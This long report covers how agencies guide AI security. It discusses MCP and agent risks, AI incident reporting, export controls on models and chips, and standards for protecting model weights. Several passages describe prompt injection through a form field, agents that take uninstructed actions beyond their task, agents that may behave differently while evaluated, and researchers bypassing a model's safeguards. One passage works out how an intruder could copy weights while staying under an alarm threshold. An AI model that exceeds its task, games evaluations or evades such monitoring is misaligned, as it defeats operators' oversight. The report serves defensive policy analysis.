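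The NSA wants organisations to draw trust boundaries between users, models, agents and tools. A trust boundary is a point where a program checks incoming data before using it. A public weather tool and a tool that reads health records belong in separate zones, and nothing should pass from the first to the second unchecked. For private data, the agency prefers an MCP server on the organisation's own machines, with a filter that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

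Another weak point is serialisation, which means turning structured data into text or bytes to send from one program to another. The receiving program then rebuilds the original structure. MCP software often does this without strict checks, so a field meant for a comment may contain code or instructions. If the receiving program rebuilds the data unsafely, it can run that code, much as a program can when it loads a malicious Pickle file.

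The usual defence is a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that a program will accept. A weather tool's schema might allow only a date and a place name of up to 100 characters. Such limits exclude a lot of input, but some fields have to accept any sentence. If the museum's form has a box for "reason for request", an instruction in that box to attach the volunteer list fits the schema. The NSA therefore advises operators to treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next, even when they have vetted the tool.

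Security teams are used to repairing endpoints, the individual programs at either end of a connection. This works for some flaws, but it can't remove a danger that comes from combining several programs. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a flaw that let attackers run code on the tester's machine, and its makers fixed it. But if an agent is connected to one server that can read private files and another that can post to a public website, it could publish those files even if both servers work as designed.

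The NSA describes a real case involving the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access to their projects, which let a compromised tool read private projects and write to public ones. Reviewing each tool separately may miss such combinations, and their number grows quickly. Ten servers make 45 possible pairs, and eleven make 55.

A user may also approve a harmless server whose operator later changes what it does, often without asking for consent again. If an order for 20 display cases reaches a supplier's system twice, the museum may get 40, because the protocol doesn't prevent a repeated message from taking effect again. The NSA recommends signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, which helps only if the software at both ends checks the signature and the time. It also recommends searching the organisation's network for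 unauthorised MCP servers. The agency considers specialised security filters for MCP too immature to rely on for sensitive data.

### Incidents, near-misses and whom to tell

If the museum's volunteer list had leaked, staff could have treated the leak as an ordinary cyber incident, because an outsider caused it. An incident is harder to classify when an agent exceeds its task without anyone telling it to. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

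The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The National Law Review explains that a computer system or its data is the target of a cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both if an agent breaks into someone else's system. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

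If the museum's agent had ordered expensive display cases that nobody had authorised, and no form had contained a hidden sentence, that could be a control incident. If a spending limit had blocked the order, it would probably be a near-miss. The leak of the volunteer list would be neither, because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA is focusing particularly on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

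The agencies ask an organisation to send CAISSI and the NSA's centre a voluntary report focused on what the agent did without authorisation and why. This is in addition to any cyber incident report the law requires. The agencies also ask the organisation to notify anyone whose systems the agent affected, and to publish details where appropriate. This domestic arrangement is separate from the incident channel between the United States and China.

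NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The voluntary accounts have features of both, since they go to named government centres but are mostly meant to help others learn. Near-misses are especially useful for this because they reveal weak controls before anyone suffers harm. They are also the easiest events to keep quiet, since nobody outside the company may ever find out.

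The mixture of duties and requests is easy to misread. The document creates no duty to notify the authorities, but a Russian article about it, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* ("The US has developed a protocol in case AI agents get out of control", 2026), lists compulsory notification among the practices. An organisation outside the frontier industry, such as the museum, can use the ordinary route in CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, which invites every organisation to report cyber incidents.

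### Whether the advice is workable

A critic could fairly call the May guidance too cautious. An organisation that keeps agents away from every sensitive task gives up much of their value, and the agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The NSA's sheet also reports that MCP is in everyday use in finance and law, where much of the work is sensitive.

The agencies urge caution because nobody can yet measure how safe an agent is. Tests can give different results after small changes in wording, cover only part of what happens in real use and miss serious problems. The agencies consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" where such gaps remain, and they warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. If an operator can't estimate how often an agent will fail, limiting the damage from each failure is a sound policy. This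 argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo and much weaker for drafts, searches and other work that a person can check easily, even when the material is somewhat sensitive.

Events since May partly support the agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article's author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number above 80, but that is his own tally and his company has an interest in the subject. The cases show that the problem is real, but they happened during training or evaluation, so they don't show how often an ordinary business's office agent will fail.

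The criticism that the advice is too general is stronger. The May guide contains more than a hundred recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and the agencies don't rank them, though they describe strict limits on privilege as critical. A museum with one part-time technician can't carry out most of them. It would do best to start with narrow permissions, human approval for anything irreversible and logs that the agent can't alter. The Russian article similarly criticizes the October practices as a checklist of existing methods with no priorities.

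The lack of novelty is partly deliberate. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine instead of starting afresh. The practices also draw on CAISI's experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are general, but this matters less because the document is for a handful of developers with large security teams, who can work out the details themselves.

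A more serious weakness of the October practices is that they offer little to the people an agent harms. TechRadar points out that none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. Developers should notify them, but notice can come late. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days to save the earliest evidence in the Australian case, and after four months that evidence would have been gone.

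NIST's plans could fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update its general guide to incident response, with one part on cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other harmful behaviour. The second part could help organisations whose agents cause harm without a break-in.

No agency has published figures on how many organisations follow the May guidance or the October practices. The four developers' disclosures are poor evidence of uptake because they began in July, before the October practices existed. Members of a NIST consortium's task group commented on those practices before publication. This suggests that some of the industry knows the practices well, but not that it applies them.

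The October practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. These predictions are plausible because courts often consider published standards in negligence cases, but they come from lawyers who work in the field. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would not cover most organisations that run agents, because they do not supply the Pentagon.

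## How security guidance reaches foreign governments

Open publication is the simplest way for American advice to reach another government. The October practices on AI incidents, for example, have no foreign co-signatory, but an official in Paris or Beijing can download them as easily as an American company can. Published advice can contain less than advice sent by other routes, because attackers read it too. Agencies use those other routes for material they want to keep from attackers, or when they want to put the recipient under an obligation.

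| Route | Who approves | Who receives | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The issuing agency | Anyone, including attackers | General practices and known attacks |
| Joint guidance | Every agency that puts its name to it | The co-authors during drafting, then everyone | Practices that all the signatories accept |
| Traffic Light Protocol | The sender | Whoever the label allows | Unpatched flaws, signs of a current attack |
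| Classified exchange | Officials with authority over foreign disclosure | Cleared officials in named countries | Intelligence on attackers, tested weaknesses, details of defences |
| Terms attached to exports | The Commerce Department, usually after consulting other departments | The foreign buyer or data-centre operator | Binding duties, such as checks on customers |

Agencies exchange information privately before they publish joint guidance. Six agencies had to agree on the text of the May guide to AI agents, and while drafting it they could discuss cases that none of them would make public. However, one agency's objection can remove a useful detail.

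The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is for sensitive material that is not classified. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the labels, and the sender chooses one for each document. TLP:RED restricts the document to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER lets them pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need it, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, such as security teams in one industry, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit on sharing.

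If CISA learned of an unpatched flaw in a popular program for serving models, it could send Canada's cyber centre a warning marked TLP:AMBER. That label would let the centre alert the hospitals it serves but not the public. Such labels have no legal force of their own, so a recipient who ignores one mainly risks getting no more warnings.

### Classification and release markings

A 2009 US executive order sets three levels of legal protection for classified information, based on how much disclosure could harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the NSA can't simply classify a security design that a company developed on its own.

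Officials add a release marking to a classified document to show which foreigners may read it, because the classification level doesn't determine this. NOFORN excludes all foreign governments and nationals. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries, so cleared British officials could receive a report marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL". Each paragraph also has its own marking. In a report on an attempted theft of weights, the paragraph on how the thief disguised the data might be releasable, while the one on how the NSA found out might be NOFORN. The agency can remove the second paragraph and send the rest.

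Someone must decide on the release before adding the marking. Under the National Disclosure Policy, which governs classified military information, an official must be satisfied that sharing it serves American foreign policy and defence aims. The recipient must protect it about as well as the United States would, and the benefit to the United States must at least equal the information's value. Separate rules for intelligence distinguish disclosure, where a foreign official sees or hears the material, from release, where the official keeps a copy. The recipient normally needs the originator's consent to pass anything to a third country.

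On 12 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump restated the NSA's authority to deal with foreign governments. The NSA's director is responsible for the security of national security systems, which handle classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. In that role the director may give foreign governments information, services and support, and sign agreements with them. Any liaison with a foreign intelligence or security service requires coordination with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA. This requirement probably covers work with the British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres, since all four belong to signals intelligence agencies.

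The memorandum applies only to national security systems, and a company's public chatbot usually isn't one. The NSA would probably have to rely on some other legal authority to brief an ally on protecting such a chatbot.

An agency has to declassify anything it learned from intelligence before publishing it. The 2009 order allows this when the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require intelligence agencies to notify Congress whenever they use that power.

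### When advice counts as an export

Unclassified advice can still be subject to export controls if it is technical enough. The Export Administration Regulations control goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

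Published information is generally exempt from US export controls. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations defines it as unclassified material that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. When the NSA posts a guidance sheet on its website, a Brazilian official can read it and an American consultant can explain it without a licence. A document labelled TLP:AMBER doesn't count as published, because the label restricts further sharing. It isn't necessarily controlled, since most security advice is too general to count as controlled technology. But a company that sends an unpublished design to a foreign ministry has to check whether it needs a licence.

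### The guidance that Congress ordered

Section 6601 of the 2026 U.S. defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires NSA guidance against theft by hostile states. The section also covers sabotage and amends an earlier statute on the NSA's AI Security Center. The guidance must include strategies to identify threats, protect systems, detect and respond to attacks, and recover from them. The director may work with outside researchers and companies that volunteer, and may lend them computing resources.

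The section doesn't name foreign governments as recipients. That omission doesn't bar them from receiving the guidance, but an ally that wanted a classified version would have to get it through the disclosure process.

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" with an open part, which foreign governments could read, and, if needed, a classified annex.

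| | Section 6601 | Playbook bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since December 2025 | Not enacted as of January 2026 |
| Attackers | Hostile states | States and other well-resourced attackers |
| Open part | Up to the NSA's director | General guidelines and best practices that companies can use |
| Classified part | Up to the NSA's director | Optional annex for detailed methods and intelligence assessments |
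| Deadline | None | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 |
| Public version | Not required | Required for the final report |

Unlike Section 6601, the bill would also require the NSA to identify any levels of security that companies couldn't reach without substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The bill states that this gives the government no new power to regulate. It would also require the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND's work.

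The main difference for foreign readers is that the bill would have required a public version of the final report, which any government could have read. If Congress had passed the bill on the same day as Section 6601, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026.

It is unclear whether the NSA has issued the guidance that Section 6601 requires. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in an April 2026 summary of the section but did not mention a finished document. A classified version could be in use without a public announcement.

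### What the June orders ask of the NSA

The White House gave the NSA further tasks in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The NSA must work with other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer early access to models in this category. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention allies. The NSA must also help set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair.

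The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, later said the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models.

A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June and deals more directly with protecting models. It gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days, until 3 October, for three relevant tasks:

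- **Partnerships with companies:** help for willing developers in securing their most advanced models, including against distillation. This can include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better protection for data centres.
- **Baseline practices:** a strategy and minimum AI security practices for the military, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role.
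- **Testing methods:** standard ways to test high-security AI systems and check that they meet requirements, at whatever classification is appropriate.

White House officials review the practices and testing methods before publication, so foreign governments may eventually be able to read some of them. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

Its one provision on allies directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens American interests, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing their findings with allies. An ally might learn from these findings that a rival state is trying to steal weights, but would still need advice on how to prevent the theft.

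The Senate bill would expand the NSA's work again by creating a test-bed for outside researchers and a three-year pilot for sharing threat information with frontier developers. As in the June documents, the main recipients would be American companies. Allies would have to rely on what the NSA publishes, co-signs or chooses to release to them.

### Access to a model is a separate matter

A government can have advice on protecting a model without permission to use it, or permission without the advice. Project Glasswing gives trusted organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Shortly before the June memorandum, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A foreign water company in the programme could use Mythos to look for flaws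 in its own network without learning how Anthropic protects the model's weights.

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw such access. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

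The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could do the same, and that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong interest in returning the models to service. The company also reported that CAISI had tested its safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

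The Commerce Department explained less in public. On 26 June it allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its spokesman said only that it had worked to keep America ahead in AI while protecting national security, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office. He later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

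The order made no exception for close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the ban still covered its foreign staff. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. Throughout those 18 days, anyone in the world could still download the NSA's advice on securing a model server.

The legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two novel steps: treating a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and treating its use through an API as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries,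 such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce would defend the order by citing distillation, arguing that access amounts to handing over the technology if a user can copy a model's abilities through its answers. The security concern is reasonable, but the essay finds the legal argument weak because a user sees only answers, not the weights or the code. The regulations also exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which restored access but did not settle whether it could issue such an order again.

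### Controls on weights and on the chips that run them

Export law treats copying weights abroad differently from answering a foreigner's prompt, because whoever receives the weights has the model itself. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, issued under President Biden, was the first to control weights specifically. It required licences for exporting the weights of closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights to most destinations without a licence, and the most advanced weights could be stored abroad only under strict security conditions.

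The rule's legal status was confusing for more than a year. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, and some accounts, including the Harvard Law Review's, date the rescission from then. But according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in force.

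The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removes the specific control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce can still restrict where weights go through its general controls on dangerous users and uses, and it showed with the June order that it is willing to act against a single company by letter.

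The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of computing power combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

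This imposes obligations on foreign companies that never deal with an American agency. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the operator won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. If an operator later starts serving restricted customers, it needs permission for chips it already has.

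BIS also puts pressure on governments. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. A separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

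These duties are meant to keep computing power from certain customers and don't include advice on protecting weights. An operator could check every customer's ownership and still leave its model servers badly secured. The diffusion rule had included security conditions for weights stored abroad and a scheme for approving trusted data centres, but both are gone. Commerce can still attach security conditions to an individual licence, but the foreign government may never see them if the licence is confidential.

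The new approach also has legal and political weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the terms for foreign operators may still change.

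### One measure at three levels of detail

The route depends on how much detail a document contains. Suppose an American developer limits how much data can leave the servers that hold a one-terabyte model, and an allied government wants to protect a similar model. The developer could describe its limit in three ways.

| Version | What it contains | What the partner can do with it | What an attacker learns |
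|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Equipment outside the model servers should limit their outgoing data to a small fraction of the weights | Design its own limit | That such limits exist, which RAND has already published |
| Threshold | The servers may send at most 4 gigabytes a day, and an alarm sounds at 3 | Compare its own figure, specify equipment and test it | How much he can take without setting off the alarm |
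| Live configuration | The device's actual settings, with addresses, software version, administrators and exceptions | Very little, unless it runs the same system or is helping to investigate a breach | Which device to attack, whose password to steal and which traffic the limit ignores |

Suppose answers to customers use 2 gigabytes on an ordinary day. An intruder who knows the alarm threshold can copy just under 1 gigabyte a day without setting it off, and would need about 1,000 days to copy the model. Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size would cut that to about 100 days. An intruder who doesn't know the threshold might try to copy 2 gigabytes and trigger the alarm on the first day. Publishing the threshold therefore makes detection harder, but the limit still slows copying.

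The live configuration is much more dangerous to share. If it shows that the device doesn't count the nightly backup, an intruder who can get into the backup connection may be able to copy the whole model in minutes. The partner gains almost nothing from those details, because its own addresses and backups are different.

The American developer can better help the partner by sharing the calculation. The daily limit equals the size of the weights divided by the number of days' warning the operator wants. For a 1,000-gigabyte model and 200 days, that is 5 gigabytes a day. If a thief could compress the weights to 100 gigabytes, the limit falls to half a gigabyte. If the partner's customers need more than that, the partner can accept less warning or divide the service into smaller groups of servers with separate limits. The partner can work this out without learning the developer's figures. The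 developer could also share its test results and a sample configuration with invented addresses.

The principle and the calculation can go into a public sheet. The developer might share its actual threshold at TLP:AMBER, if the partner has a reason to know it. The live configuration should normally stay with the operator.

### Whether good security survives publication

An old argument for publishing almost everything comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system, as long as the key stays secret. Modern cryptography follows this rule. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard in an open competition in which rival teams attacked one another's designs, and governments and banks around the world now rely on the standard.

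Several protections for AI models still work when their details are public. An attacker who understands digital signatures still can't forge one without the private key, and an attacker who knows about two-person control still needs a second person to take part. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as academic researchers did with trusted execution environments.

Another reason for foreign governments to prefer published designs is that they can examine them without having to trust the NSA. In 2014 NIST dropped a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Because the design was public, researchers had been able to show that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. An ally that received a similar design in a classified briefing would have had far fewer people to check it.

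But the argument depends on having a cryptographic key, which is random and which its owner can usually replace quickly. Many defences around a model have no equivalent. An alarm for unusual traffic works less well once the attacker knows what counts as unusual, and the same is true of the published warning signs of distillation. Some weaknesses also take years to repair, so a detailed list of the data centres whose processors are open to attacks through the memory slots would help attackers long before it helped anyone else.

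An agency can decide how widely to share a document by asking what the operator would have to change if it leaked. The operator would not have to change anything if the principle of limiting outgoing data leaked, so the agency can publish it. If the alarm threshold leaked, the operator could change that one number within minutes, though it can't go below what customers use. A leak of the live configuration could require several days' work on addresses, accounts and backup routes. If a leak would require a new building or new chips, the agency should restrict the document to the few people who need it. The operator should start planning the replacement even if nothing leaks, because a capable attacker may find the weakness without the document.

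## From national guidance to standards that other countries accept

A foreign government that receives good security advice still can't tell whether a company follows it. To find out, the government needs a standard precise enough that two assessors examining the same system will reach the same result. If the assessor works in another country, the government also needs a reason to trust that assessor.

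### Why advice is hard to audit

The NSA's 2024 deployment sheet tells operators to "aggressively isolate weight storage". Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a separate cloud account that 40 administrators can open. One auditor might pass this because the account is separate, and another might fail it because 40 people is too many. Both would be reading the sheet correctly, because it doesn't specify how many people may have access or whether the copy in the accelerators' memory counts as storage, and an auditor can't measure "aggressively".

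The agencies had good reason to write this way, because their readers range from small manufacturers to ministries and each reader has to adapt the advice. But an auditor needs a condition that a system either meets or doesn't.

Formal standards can have the same weakness. ETSI, a European standards body, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has one provision specifically about protecting weights, which is that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" if the weights could be confidential. This is therefore a requirement, but two auditors could disagree about "proportionate" just as easily as about "aggressively".

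### Two-person control as a testable requirement

The same 2024 sheet recommends two-person control of weights, which is easier to turn into a requirement an auditor can check. The table shows one way to write that requirement, with illustrative figures.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody may read, copy or export decrypted weights, or obtain the key to them, until two authorised people with different managers have approved that particular action. Changing this rule also takes two people. |
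| Test | The assessor lists every route to the weights, including backups, the key server and the cloud company's administration console. On each route, the assessor tries to reach the weights with one person's approval, to give both approvals from two accounts, and to switch the rule off alone. |
| Evidence | The key server's settings, a year of its logs from storage that nobody can alter, the approval records, a staff list that shows managers, and a record of the assessor's attempts. |
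| Pass condition | Every attempt by one person fails and sets off an alarm within five minutes. Every release of the key in the logs matches two earlier approvals. A single exception fails the system. |

The serving software needs a separate clause because it can't wait for two people at every restart. Instead, two people could approve each version in advance. The key server would then release the key only to machines that prove, through attestation, that they are running an approved version.

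The pass condition covers every release of the key because a sample can easily miss a theft. Suppose there are 2,000 releases in a year and the assessor checks 60 at random. If 100 releases lacked a second approval, the chance of missing them all is about 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. But a thief needs the key only once, and if only two releases lacked approval, the chance of missing both is about 94 per cent. A program can compare all 2,000 releases with the approval records in seconds.

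The assessor can test only the listed routes, so the requirement works best alongside a register of every copy, including any on old test disks.

### The nearest things to an international standard

Five existing documents come closest to a standard for AI security. None of them includes a two-person rule as specific as the one above.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Legal force | Coverage of weights |
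|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays | A concept paper and one outline; final versions planned for 2027 | Voluntary | Planned, mainly in a volume for developers |
| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Published in January 2025; due for an update to match ETSI's standard | Voluntary | General principles, which ETSI built on |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025; national adoption due by 30 September 2026 | Voluntary | One general sentence, plus related provisions |
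| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | 25 security objectives, each with a measure |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | Recommended, but relevant to official reviews of public AI services | Little; mostly training data and the content of answers |

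The ETSI standard shows how national advice can spread. It builds on the British and American guidelines of 2023 and on the UK government's code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI turned this material into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard that December. National standards bodies then had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Serbia, which is outside the EU, had already published it as a national standard in March, according to ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

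Moving from joint guidelines to national standards took almost three years. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls the resulting standard global, which is fair in that anyone may use it, but a country that adopts the text hasn't agreed to accept another country's assessments. For that, assessors would need a common test method, and according to techUK, ETSI's companion document on assessment was still in development in January 2026.

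Adopting the standard doesn't make it law either. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows it isn't automatically presumed to comply with the AI Act. The standard's provisions are still useful to a buyer writing a contract. For example, it requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they supply and to protect their APIs against attempts to reverse engineer a model.

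The EU code is much more specific about weights. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds weights. They also agree to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and review who has access at least every six months. Other commitments are to limit the rate of output from interfaces that can reach the weights and to check the backgrounds of staff who could read or alter the weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

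Signatories must also name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND assigned almost exactly this attacker to SL3, the middle of its five security levels. The code also lists "other expected threat actors", so a developer that expects a hostile state to attack should include it, but each developer decides for itself whether it expects such an attack.

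The code's security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and even they are exempt from the security commitment for a model weaker than one that anybody can download. This exemption is sensible for theft, since a thief could download the stronger model instead, but less so for tampering, since altered weights can harm a hospital that uses even a weak model.

Signing the code of practice is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways. Following the code also isn't conclusive proof that a provider meets its legal duties. Companies outside Europe that want to sell there still have a strong reason to take the code seriously.

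NIST's overlays are further behind. An overlay adapts selected controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), recorded the project's new name on 20 October but still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The overlay for developers, which should matter most for model weights, is the third of four planned.

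The January outline covers the use of predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. It includes a control against exfiltration and advises organisations to test whether outsiders can extract information about the model. Its incomplete list of controls omits dual authorisation, the catalogue's name for two-person control. The outline also assumes that a breach would have a moderate impact, the middle of three federal categories. That assumption would be strange for frontier weights, and NIST intends to revisit it. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. However, a government contract could make them binding.

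China's standard is closer to a finished test, but mostly for unacceptable content rather than theft of model weights. A 2024 technical document that preceded it required reviewers to ask a model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. An auditor can apply that threshold, which is meant to exclude certain political content. But it doesn't measure whether an intruder could copy the weights, so a certificate based on it wouldn't help a foreign government worried about theft.

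### Who would check, and what it would cost

A precise standard still needs somebody to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes three possible compliance schemes and a fourth approach that has no compliance scheme. It draws on interviews and on seven American schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

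| Approach | Who checks | Burden on developers | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A federal regulator, with government teams trying to break in | Highest | Deadlines for repairs, then fines, suspension and publicity |
| Authorisation for federal use | Independent assessors, under a federal office | Medium, and only for companies that opt in | Loss of permission to supply federal agencies |
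| Certification by an industry consortium | Independent auditors and a committee of the consortium | Low | Loss of the certificate, and publicity |
| Self-regulation with government support | Mainly the company itself | Lowest | Whatever customers decide |

Under the enforced scheme, Congress would turn NIST's AI centre into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. Developers would register their models, and models trained with more computing would face stricter rules. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would aim to stop state attackers. This threshold is easy to check but is only a proxy for danger. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing, and that model would face looser rules.

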